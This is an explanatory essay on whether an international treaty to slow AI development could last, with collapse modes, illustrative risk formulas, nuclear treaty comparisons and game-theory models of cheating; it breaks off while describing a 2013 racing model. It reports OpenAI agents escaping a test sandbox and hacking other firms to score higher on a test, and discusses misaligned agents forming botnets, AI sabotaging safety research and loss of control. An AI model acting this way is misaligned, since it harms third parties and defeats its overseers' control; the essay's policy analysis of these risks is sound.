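# Can a Treaty to Slow AI Last, and What Happens to Safety if It Collapses?

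## What an AI slowdown is meant to achieve, and the ways one can end

An AI slowdown is any agreed or imposed reduction in the pace at which AI capabilities advance. The extreme case is a halt, or pause, in which development stops for a time. Much of the debate in 2026 concerns a milder form called pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) uses the word for a regime in which companies keep training better models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and opposes a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

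As of December 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies are calling for slower development or for shared limits on it (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). No binding international limit exists. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but President Trump rejected global regulation at talks with President Xi in November (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

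### What the time is for

Capabilities are what AI systems can do, whether or not they do what people want. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had been in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The same capability can help an engineer repair the software or a criminal break into it.

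Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed a failure of alignment. Some of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the sealed environment in which the company was testing them, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of at least two other firms, according to Axios. The agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test that OpenAI meant as a measure of their skill.

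Nobody yet knows how to rule such behaviour out. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister in late November that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Consistency matters because a model can behave well on nearly every task and still do serious harm on a few. Safety work is broader than alignment because it also includes testing, security and human oversight.

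The July incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents just as misaligned but more capable might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical capability is the level at which a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe that people could not reverse. The botnet arguably falls short of that, because people could clean or replace the machines at enormous cost, though Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing from there. No one can say in advance exactly where the critical level lies, so a slowdown has to start some way below it, when the danger still looks speculative to many of the people who would have to agree.

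How soon AI gets there depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Parts of this are already happening. Axios reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Writing code is only part of research, and people remain involved. But the British Prime Minister's Office warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that a point is approaching where AI development could need little or no human participation, and AI could improve itself in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. If that happens, a month of unrestrained development will be worth far more than it is now, both to a developer that keeps going and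 to one that cheats.

Supporters of a slowdown argue that AI capabilities are advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. In July, employees of the biggest AI companies asked the US government in an open letter for a slower pace so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers spent it on alignment. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a somewhat different aim, which is to limit how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. More time would not by itself meet that aim. OpenAI thinks even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding,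 so developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

Competition discourages developers from slowing down. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma: everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but a company that slows alone risks losing to its competitors. Governments face the same problem. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead is how far the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival, usually measured in months. It roughly limits how long the front-runner can slow down alone before the rival catches up.

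### What a slowdown can slow

A training run is the long computation, often on many thousands of chips, that turns data into a working model. A limit on training runs might cap their size or force a gap between them. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently imposed a small gap of this kind on itself, delaying the main training of its next model by six weeks. The largest runs are an obvious target for an international agreement because they need data centres that are hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a cap that is strict at first may be loose by its third year.

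Limits on chip production, further upstream, work slowly because the chips already in data centres keep running. The United States already imposes a slowdown on China by restricting chip sales. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, remained the best chip Chinese buyers could get under licence. In November, the Commerce Department moved to restrict the chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said, according to AsiaOne, that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chip supply, an effort he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls are working for now, but China has a strong reason to end its dependence on imported chips.

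A third kind of rule targets research, by forbidding certain experiments or restricting the use of AI in carrying them out. Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, which would directly slow recursive self-improvement. Inspectors would find such rules hard to police from outside, because a better training method may be a few pages of code, which is harder to detect than a data centre's power use and heat.

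Limits on deployment, the release of a model to customers, are much easier to observe. They give hospitals, banks and software companies time to prepare, and they keep a dangerous tool away from the public. They do less to limit development. Claude Mythos had not been released when it found those old security flaws, and an unreleased model can still help build its successor. A ban on deployment would reduce the revenue that pays for the next training run, which might slow capabilities indirectly, but a company with patient investors could keep developing models for a long time without releasing them.

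### Who can bind whom

A single company can slow down without anyone's permission. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading developers could in theory do so at any time. Competition, investors, and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China hold them back. Even if a company promises to slow down, its management can usually drop the promise if it changes its mind.

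An industry-wide agreement removes some of the fear of losing to a domestic rival, but it faces legal and enforcement problems. Competition law is generally hostile to rivals who agree to hold back their products, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. For enforcement, Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, much as supervisors work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. This seems broadly right. Evaluators with no power to punish could not stop a company from breaking the agreement, though they could still tell the other companies about it, which would have some value.

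A state can bind every company on its territory by law, including those that would never have signed a voluntary accord. Amodei now says that only a legal mandate would ensure that every company complies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objects that large companies can absorb the cost of such rules and small ones cannot, so the rules would protect the companies asking for them. Even a well-designed national law would not bind developers in other countries. American developers and officials fear that if the United States slowed alone, it would lose its lead to China, whose open-weight models (ones that anybody can download and run) are catching up, according to Axios.

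The remaining option is a treaty among several states. It could cover all the main competitors at once, but no higher authority exists to punish a great power that breaks it. Each party has to rely on verification, which means checking that the others are keeping to the limits, and on its own ability to start racing again if they are not. One expert thinks that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). A plausible reason is that inspectors can count missile silos, while a trained model is a set of files that someone can copy. Each state would also need national laws that apply the treaty to its companies, because a US promise to China does not by itself bind OpenAI.

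### Four ways a slowdown ends early

Suppose that the United States and China sign a treaty that caps the size of training runs for five years. The treaty collapses if it ends before it has served its purpose. That could happen in any of these ways:

1. Secret cheating. One government keeps its declared data centres under the cap and trains a larger model at a site the inspectors do not know about. On paper the treaty is still in force, but it now restrains only the party that obeys it.

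2. Open withdrawal. One government announces that the cap no longer serves its national security, gives whatever notice the treaty requires, and resumes large training runs. Its rival loses the treaty but at least knows where it stands.

3. Expiry. The five years pass, negotiators fail to agree on an extension, and the cap lapses without anyone having broken it. Both sides have known the date from the start, so each can spend the final year buying chips and planning the runs it will begin the next morning.

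4. Erosion. The parties allow an exception for medical research, then one for military defence, then a higher cap for companies that promise extra testing. No single exception kills the treaty. After enough of them, capabilities advance about as fast as they would have done without it.

These endings can overlap. A government that discovers cheating has a good excuse to withdraw, and one that expects the treaty to lapse may start cheating a little early. They differ most in how much warning they give. Arms-control specialists call a party's dash past an agreed limit, open or secret, a breakout. The breakout time is how long the party needs to reach the forbidden result. If a forbidden model takes two years to build, a rival can notice, protest and respond, but if it takes two months, even an open withdrawal with proper notice could leave the rival too little time.

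Unlike in the four cases above, a slowdown can also end because the safety work is done. The parties lift the cap because they have good evidence that the next, more capable systems will act as intended, or that people could catch and stop them if they did not. To an outsider this could look like expiry or withdrawal, since big training runs start again in every case. The difference is the evidence, and there is little of it at present. The AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Without an agreed test, a government that had grown tired of the cap could declare the work finished, and its rivals would struggle to prove it wrong. Negotiators can avoid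 that argument by fixing an end date, but the cap might then end before the researchers are ready. A cap that lasts until developers pass a test might never end, which would make it much harder to get anyone to sign.

Anyone weighing a proposed slowdown therefore has to ask whether it will last and, if it doesn't, whether the world will be safer or less safe afterwards than if nobody had slowed down. A failed slowdown can leave behind useful things, such as finished alignment research and experienced inspectors. It can also leave an overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas that allows a sudden jump in capabilities, along with a smaller lead for the more careful side and less trust between rivals. So a slowdown that lasted only a year might still have been worth having if researchers used the year well, while one that stayed in force for ten years could turn out worse than no agreement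 if a party cheated throughout.

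## Why the worth of a slowdown depends on how long it lasts and how the time is used

Suppose every AI developer, including safety researchers, stopped work for three years and then started again. People would get three more years without dangerous AI, which is worth something. But the developers would restart with the same models and the same gaps in their understanding, so a disaster would be about as likely as before, only later. On this argument, delay makes AI safer only if safety work advances faster than capabilities in the meantime.

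Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, breaks the problem into three factors. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.)

- Safety progress is people's ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is their ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step in development involves.
- Capability restraint is their ability to steer development, or hold it back, when safety requires it.

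A slowdown is a form of capability restraint that provides time for safety work. The value of that time depends on how fast safety work progresses. Governments also need risk evaluation, because they have to know when to begin the slowdown and when the safety work is done.

Carlsmith thinks the basic case for restraint is obvious. Safety work takes time, even if AI systems do most of it.

### What people would do with the time

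Amodei did not support a pause in 2023, when one was first widely discussed, because he saw no good way for researchers to use it. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in complicated ways, so researchers can provoke the behaviour, look for its causes and test remedies.

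This conclusion is convenient for the head of an AI company, but it seems right for work that requires experiments on capable models. It is weaker for other work, since in 2023 mathematicians could have worked on alignment theory and governments could have trained inspectors.

Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of OpenAI's escaped agents while calling for an immediate pause. Patel replied this September that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely, and asked "Pause to do what?", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). But he would support a pause to make sure that the AI systems about to start an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) are well monitored, reliably aligned and capable of aligning their successors. That work needs models close to the ones that would set off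 the explosion.

If AI systems do most of the research during a pause, the people in charge have to decide which models to trust with it. A more capable model works faster but could do more harm if it is misaligned, perhaps by sabotaging the research. Managers who are too timid would waste the pause, while reckless ones could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Some alignment researchers think safety research could go more than ten times faster under good management than under bad. On that view, one year under an experienced safety researcher may be worth more than three under the average head of an AI company. Nobody has run such a pause, so the factor of ten is a guess. Still, it seems right that better management would speed up the research, and it is probably easier to arrange than a treaty that lasts ten times as long.

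Companies would also have to decide what to do with the staff who now make models more capable. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving suggests moving them to alignment and product work as part of a pause by a single company, which would resume training if its rivals did not follow. Irving thinks the companies' present alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they would keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. Reed reports that Irving would therefore slow down now and use the time for a much broader range of theory and experiments.

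AI-run alignment research needs chips and access to capable models, so the rules of a slowdown have to leave room for it. Carlsmith calls stopping dangerous work "red-lighting" and approving the next step once it is safe "green-lighting". A treaty that only red-lights would be simpler, but it could block this research. Green-lighting is manageable within one country, where a company can show its evidence to a regulator that does not build AI itself. It is harder between the United States and China, because an international evaluator would see an American company's training methods, and the US government would assume that any Chinese staff might pass them on. Those methods could then speed up a secret project, which would shorten the time the slowdown could last. Carlsmith sees no easy way round this unless the leading country gives up its secrets.

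Some uses of a slowdown require it to last much longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who advocate an international ban, want to enhance human intelligence until people are clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the enhancements, create the enhanced people and wait for them to do the research. Copying human brains into computers could eventually be faster, but he thinks it is quite far off, and fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

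The word "only" in the original argument is too strong, however, because a slowdown can be useful even without advances in alignment. Hospitals and banks can repair old software, AI companies can protect their models against theft, and legislators can write rules. The public can have a say in how people use the technology, which Amodei also gives as a reason for wanting time. Carlsmith adds that the parties could use some of the time to strengthen the slowdown itself. These measures do more to limit the damage from a misaligned system than to prevent one from arising. A slowdown that produced good laws but no alignment research would therefore be worth something, but probably not enough if the danger is a system that people cannot stop.

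### Whether to slow down early or late

Patel's objection is partly about timing. A pause at the last safe moment would give researchers the most realistic models to study and the fastest AI assistants, and the danger would be easier for the public to see by then. But nobody knows when the last safe moment is.

In November, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated whether to pause AI now in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects that unless they slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to misaligned systems within a couple of years. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. They disagree mainly about the chance of a software-only singularity, in which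 AI systems find ever more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and so make perhaps ten years' progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. The episode's subtitle gives another argument for waiting, which is that if the pause comes now, people still won't understand what is at stake.

Despite their different odds, both men agree that the world needs a plan, and even a one-in-ten chance of losing control within three years would justify a good deal of preparation. But Erdil's odds do support not using a short pause yet. If governments can manage only one year-long pause and they use it in 2027, but the danger comes in 2032, they may have little political support left for another.

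But waiting is also dangerous, because governments may later find it harder to restrain AI, even if they want to. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines events and changes in AI development that would have this effect. One plausible example is cheaper training, which would let more people build a dangerous model outside any agreement. Carlsmith recommends "building the brakes" early, so that governments have the means to slow development and can use them when the evidence is strong enough. They would give up much less than by stopping now, and could still stop later. Starting too early would lose governments some benefits and goodwill, but starting too late is the worse mistake because they may not get another chance.

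A slowdown can also be spread over several levels of capability. A halt gives researchers a lot of time at one level and then perhaps very little at each later one. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore argues that pauses do not maximise the time spent in the critical windows. It recommends adjustable limits on the computing power used for AI research and a tax on deploying highly capable models. Amodei also wants to slow down at "this most treacherous stretch" while continuing development.

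Gentler limits can be in force for a long time without delaying AI progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that this rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is adopting as an experiment would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next main training run would gain only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. All these figures are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last is slightly too low. Still, they are a reason to measure a slowdown by how much it delays AI progress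 rather than by how long its rules are in force.

### What waiting costs

Even a perfectly enforced slowdown delays any benefits of safe AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled how this delay affects people alive today, assuming that safe superintelligence would greatly extend and improve their lives. Each year of delay then means that some of them die before it arrives. Carlsmith reports Bostrom's finding that a slowdown of a few years may be worthwhile once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe, but one of a decade or more is not. This holds even if the initial risk is 99%, because waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls fast enough during the delay.

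Carlsmith accepts the structure of Bostrom's argument but thinks his figure for the background risk of death, 2.5% a year, is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. For civilisation as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as an engineered pandemic. Delay is then worthwhile as long as each year of it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for several years, especially for anyone who gives weight to future generations, though maybe not for decades. But advocates of delay cannot reasonably demand near-certainty of safety before restarting, because if another year would cut the AI risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the other dangers of that year would be larger.

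Real slowdowns carry further risks. Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. A national regulator can approve aircraft without building any, but no similar neutral body has authority over the great powers, so a global slowdown might push AI development into one joint project or rely on one country's military dominance. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian states. A clumsy effort could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. An overhang could also build up during the slowdown, and society might not be ready for it when the slowdown ends. If governments never agree to a slowdown, the work of promoting one could be wasted.

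Some people also fear that development would never restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment, so a pause would probably scare off investors and bring on an AI winter. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear hard to understand because she thinks people are unlikely to forget about so valuable a technology for an extremely long time. Grace's view seems more plausible, since investors would have a strong reason to return once the limits ended, and rival states would also have a military reason to resume development. The danger that a slowdown ends too soon looks larger.

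### A simple model of a slowdown that might collapse

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of an irreversible AI catastrophe is 40% without a slowdown, and that every two extra years of safety work halve it. After t extra years the risk is:

R(t) = 40% × 2^(−t/2)

Two years bring it down to 20%, four years to 10% and ten years to a little over 1%.

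Suppose governments agree to stop advancing AI capabilities for ten years, so that each year of the halt gives one extra year of safety work. Ten years is an ambitious goal, but Kokotajlo's group has published a scenario with a similar timeline, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal and spend a decade working cautiously on alignment.

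The halt may not last. Let c be the collapse rate, the chance per year that a slowdown still in force comes to an end, and let T be the planned length of ten years. The formulas apply the rate continuously, so a rate of 0.3 works out as a 26% chance of collapse within any twelve months. The average length of the slowdown is:

L = (1 − e^(−cT)) / c

At a collapse rate of 0.3, the slowdown lasts 3.2 years on average and has a 5% chance of lasting the full ten years. At a rate of 0.05, it lasts 7.9 years on average and has a 61% chance of lasting all ten.

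The average risk that remains is:

Risk = 40% × [ c/(c+k) × (1 − e^(−(c+k)T)) + e^(−(c+k)T) ], where k = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35

The first term in the square brackets covers slowdowns that collapse within ten years, and the second covers those that last the full ten. The risk falls from 40% to about 19% at a collapse rate of 0.3, and to about 6% at a rate of 0.05. At the higher rate, putting the average length of 3.2 years into the first formula would give 13%. The risk is higher than that because slowdowns that collapse within months leave nearly all of it in place.

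So far the model assumes that developers who resume the race make up none of the delay, but an overhang might let them catch up quickly. If they make up half of the delay after a collapse, k becomes k/2 in the first part of the brackets and the second part stays the same. The remaining risk at a collapse rate of 0.3 is then about 25%.

The resumed race could also be more dangerous than the original one, for instance if the rivals trusted each other less and skipped more tests. If it were about 1.6 times as dangerous, the average risk would return to 40% (25% × 1.6 = 40%), erasing the slowdown's whole average benefit. Slowdowns that collapsed within about 2.7 years would then have left the world worse off than no slowdown, and only longer ones would have helped.

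The model represents how well people use the time as the speed at which risk falls. If bad management makes safety research ten times slower during the stable slowdown, which has a collapse rate of 0.05, halving the risk takes twenty years. The remaining risk is then about 31%, compared with 19% for the fragile but well-run slowdown, which gets there in less than half the time.

The same curve shows when to end the slowdown. Each further year removes less risk than the one before, and eventually less than a year of waiting adds. That happens after roughly four and a half years with Bostrom's background risk of 2.5%, about eight with Carlsmith's 0.75%, and about fourteen with Carlsmith's 0.1% for civilisation as a whole. These answers depend on made-up numbers for AI risk, but they illustrate why two people can agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether a decade is too long.

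### If alignment is all or nothing

The halving rule assumes that safety work pays off gradually. Suppose instead that alignment needs a fixed five years of work. Before that the risk stays at 40%, because the half-finished methods fail when they meet a more capable system, and afterwards it drops to nearly nothing. The chance that the slowdown lasts long enough is:

P(at least 5 years) = e^(−5c)

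That is 22% at a collapse rate of 0.3 and 78% at a rate of 0.05. The average remaining risk is the 40% multiplied by the chance of falling short.

| Slowdown | Remaining risk if safety work pays off gradually | Remaining risk if it needs five full years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Three years, certain to last | 14% | 40% |
| Ten years planned, collapse rate 0.3 | 19% | 31% |
| Ten years planned, collapse rate 0.05 | 6% | 9% |

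In the gradual case, the fragile slowdown captures most of the available benefit, so governments should generally accept a weak deal if they can't get a strong one. A short halt that is certain to last is even better than the fragile slowdown. In the all-or-nothing case, the short halt achieves nothing, and most of the benefit comes from making the ten-year deal stable. The fragile deal removes 9 percentage points of risk, and strengthening it removes another 22. The fragile deal's benefit is also easier to lose in this case. A resumed race only 1.3 times as dangerous would cancel it, even if the developers made up none of the lost time.

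People who seem to disagree about diplomacy may actually disagree about how the benefits of a slowdown grow with its length. Amodei's high hopes for an extra year or two make sense if progress is gradual and the early gains are large. Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable, because researchers would do the easiest work first, and thinks even a temporary success could make a significant difference. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence. His group thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown of that length would probably require an international agreement.

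Both pictures have some merit. Better monitoring, testing and security each catch some failures, so a year's work on them would probably be useful for systems around the human level. Beyond that level, Irving's worry applies, since a method can work on every system people can check and then fail on the first one they can't. If so, a short slowdown could make the next few generations of AI considerably safer but do much less about superintelligence.

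### How often treaties collapse

Nobody has a record of AI treaties from which to estimate a collapse rate, though countries rarely withdraw from treaties in general. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, a period in which countries made more than 5,000 such treaties. Since a typical treaty has several parties and stays in force for many years, the chance that a given country leaves a given treaty in a given year must be well below 1%. But most of those treaties deal with matters such as trade, transport or fishing, where cheating rarely threatens anyone's survival. Helfer's count also leaves out cases where countries broke a treaty without withdrawing from it.

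Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer comparison. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, lasted from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of ground-launched missiles from 1988 until 2019, when the United States left and accused Russia of cheating. New START, a cap on long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026. The three treaties lasted about 76 years in total and all ended, which gives a collapse rate of 0.04 per year.

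The formal dates overstate how long two of these treaties worked. American officials believe that Russia began testing a forbidden missile around 2008, eleven years before the INF Treaty ended, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Counting only the years when each treaty was working properly raises the rate to about 0.05.

A larger bias runs in the other direction, because a sample of only treaties that ended makes treaties look more fragile than they are. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, are both still in force, although North Korea left the latter. Including them lowers the rate to about 0.015. That figure may be too low, because it leaves out agreements that never took effect, such as the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the US Senate did not ratify. With so few cases, any rate between 0.01 and 0.1 would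 be defensible for a nuclear treaty.

An AI treaty would probably do worse. The nuclear powers already had enough weapons to deter an attack, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed much, whereas a hidden AI project might give its owner a decisive advantage. Cheating would also take less computing power every year. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that pace, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Progress would presumably slow if governments restricted research and the chips used for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

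The collapse rate for an AI treaty would therefore tend to rise over time unless the parties kept tightening the limits on chips. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding the line for at least a few years, and possibly a fair amount longer, but he has serious doubts about decades. A contributor to the research group Anima Labs who goes by the name antra is more pessimistic, arguing in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* that no one could regulate the training of new AI systems for more than three or four years before somebody defected, and probably not for that long. Antra argues that the reward for cheating is enormous and that an AI system, unlike a nuclear weapon, is useful to its owner even in secret.

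Someone who opposes a pause has informally judged that a treaty would last three or four years on average, which corresponds to a collapse rate of about 0.3 a year. The nuclear record suggests a rate of 0.05 or less, but those treaties were easier to keep. The rate for a well-designed AI treaty seems most likely to fall between the two, and closer to 0.3 if verification is weak.

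## When rivals keep to a limit, and how a race cuts into safety

A government usually breaks a treaty because it expects to gain, and how much it gains depends on how its rivals respond. A collapse rate leaves out these choices and treats the end of a treaty as a chance event. Game theory studies them mathematically. One of its oldest models, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, gives the conditions under which rivals keep to a limit that no higher authority enforces. A model from 2013 describes what happens to safety when they race instead.

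### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose two governments have agreed to cap training runs. Each year, each of them either keeps to the cap or secretly breaks it, and the outcome is worth a certain number of points to it:

- T if it cheats while its rival complies
- R if both comply
- P if both race

T is larger than R, R is larger than P, and a government does worst if it complies while its rival cheats. A government that thinks only about the current year will therefore cheat whatever it expects its rival to do. Both governments then race and get P, although both would prefer R.

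If governments face the same choice every year, each can make its restraint conditional by complying until it catches its rival cheating and then racing permanently. Let d be the weight a government puts on next year relative to this year. If d is 0.9, a benefit a year away counts for nine tenths of the same benefit now. Let k be the number of years a government can cheat before its rival detects it and starts racing.

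A government that always complies gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A cheat gets T for k years and P in every year after that:

T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + P × d^k/(1 − d)

Complying is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k, which rearranges to:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If detection takes one year, restraint holds as long as d is at least 0.5, which does not require much patience from a government. If detection takes two years, d must be at least 0.71. If the prize for cheating rises to T = 20, the right-hand side becomes 17/19, and d must be at least 0.89 with one-year detection or 0.95 with two-year detection.

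The value of d depends on the treaty's chance of surviving as well as on a government's patience. If the treaty might collapse for some unrelated reason, the future benefits of complying may never arrive, and d shrinks in proportion. At the collapse rate of 0.3 used earlier, a treaty has a 74% chance of surviving any given year, so even a perfectly patient government has a d of no more than 0.74. That is just enough for T = 5 if detection takes two years, but too low for T = 20 at every detection time tested. At a collapse rate of 0.05, the maximum is 0.95, which is just enough for T = 20 if detection takes two years, but not if it takes three. Doubts about a treaty are therefore partly self-fulfilling, because a government that expects the treaty to end soon has less to lose by cheating now.

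A fixed end date causes a similar problem. Nobody can punish cheating in the final year, so both sides cheat then. That leaves neither with anything to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments are unlikely to reason so strictly, and the hope of an extension helps, but the risk is a good reason to negotiate that extension well before the last year.

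The penalty in this model is also harsh, since one false alarm would end the treaty permanently. With a milder penalty, such as two years of racing followed by another attempt, the treaty would survive mistakes better, but the penalty would deter less. Even if the condition holds, two governments that expect a race will both race, because neither gains by complying alone.

### When one breakout can win the contest

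The argument so far assumes that the penalty for cheating comes while it can still hurt the cheat. Suppose the secret project produces an AI system that can disable the rival's data centres, or gives its owner a lead that nobody can close. When the rival discovers the cheating, it can no longer return to an even race. The cheat keeps getting T every year, which is more than R, so no amount of patience makes complying the better choice.

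Most breakouts would be less certain than that. Let w be the chance that a breakout wins the whole contest before the rival can respond. The condition becomes:

(1 − w) × d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Even if d is almost 1, restraint now requires w to be below 50% when T is 5 and below about 11% when T is 20. For the Cold War nuclear treaties, w was close to zero.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the danger of secret cheating grows during a pause. A leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop advancing capabilities, but the follower might secretly resume. If it did so at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. This is longer than its six-month lag because about four fifths of its progress had come from ideas spreading from the leader, and it has fewer of these to draw on as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during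 the pause, so the follower would need only 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and only 5.7 months after two.

The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example, the agreement reaches that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start. If both countries also commit to matching, verified safety research, it lasts 25.5 months. The pause in *AI 2040: Plan A* is supposed to last five years, so it would need considerably better conditions than these.

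Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the national payoffs in the example. In the model, a temporary lead is also decisive. Under the same assumptions, a follower that broke out on the first day would overtake a leader who waited out a full three-year pause, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The 18.9-month figure therefore isn't a forecast. The direction of the result looks much more reliable, because a fixed cap becomes easier to break as chips accumulate.

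In this model, monitors don't need to catch every cheat. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. The formula above gives the same figure with Gan's payoffs. But if a government tried a breakout anyway, perhaps because it had misjudged its own interests, it would have a 68% chance of succeeding, and a defence ministry would probably want better odds of stopping it.

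The threat to resume racing also has to be believable. In Gan's example, a two-sided race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and a one-sided race 20%, and a betrayed government does better by racing than by staying paused. If the two-sided risk were above about 53%, with everything else unchanged, that government would do better to stay paused and let the cheat win. The cheat would know this, so extreme danger can weaken the threat that sustains a treaty.

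An agreement that is easy to leave may still be stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging agreements by how much defecting first raises a state's chance of winning the race. It concludes that a verification-based agreement would probably do well on this measure, because a state could defect suddenly but would struggle to build a large lead.

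### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race with no agreement, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

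A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, meaning how much worse a rival's safe victory is than one's own. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

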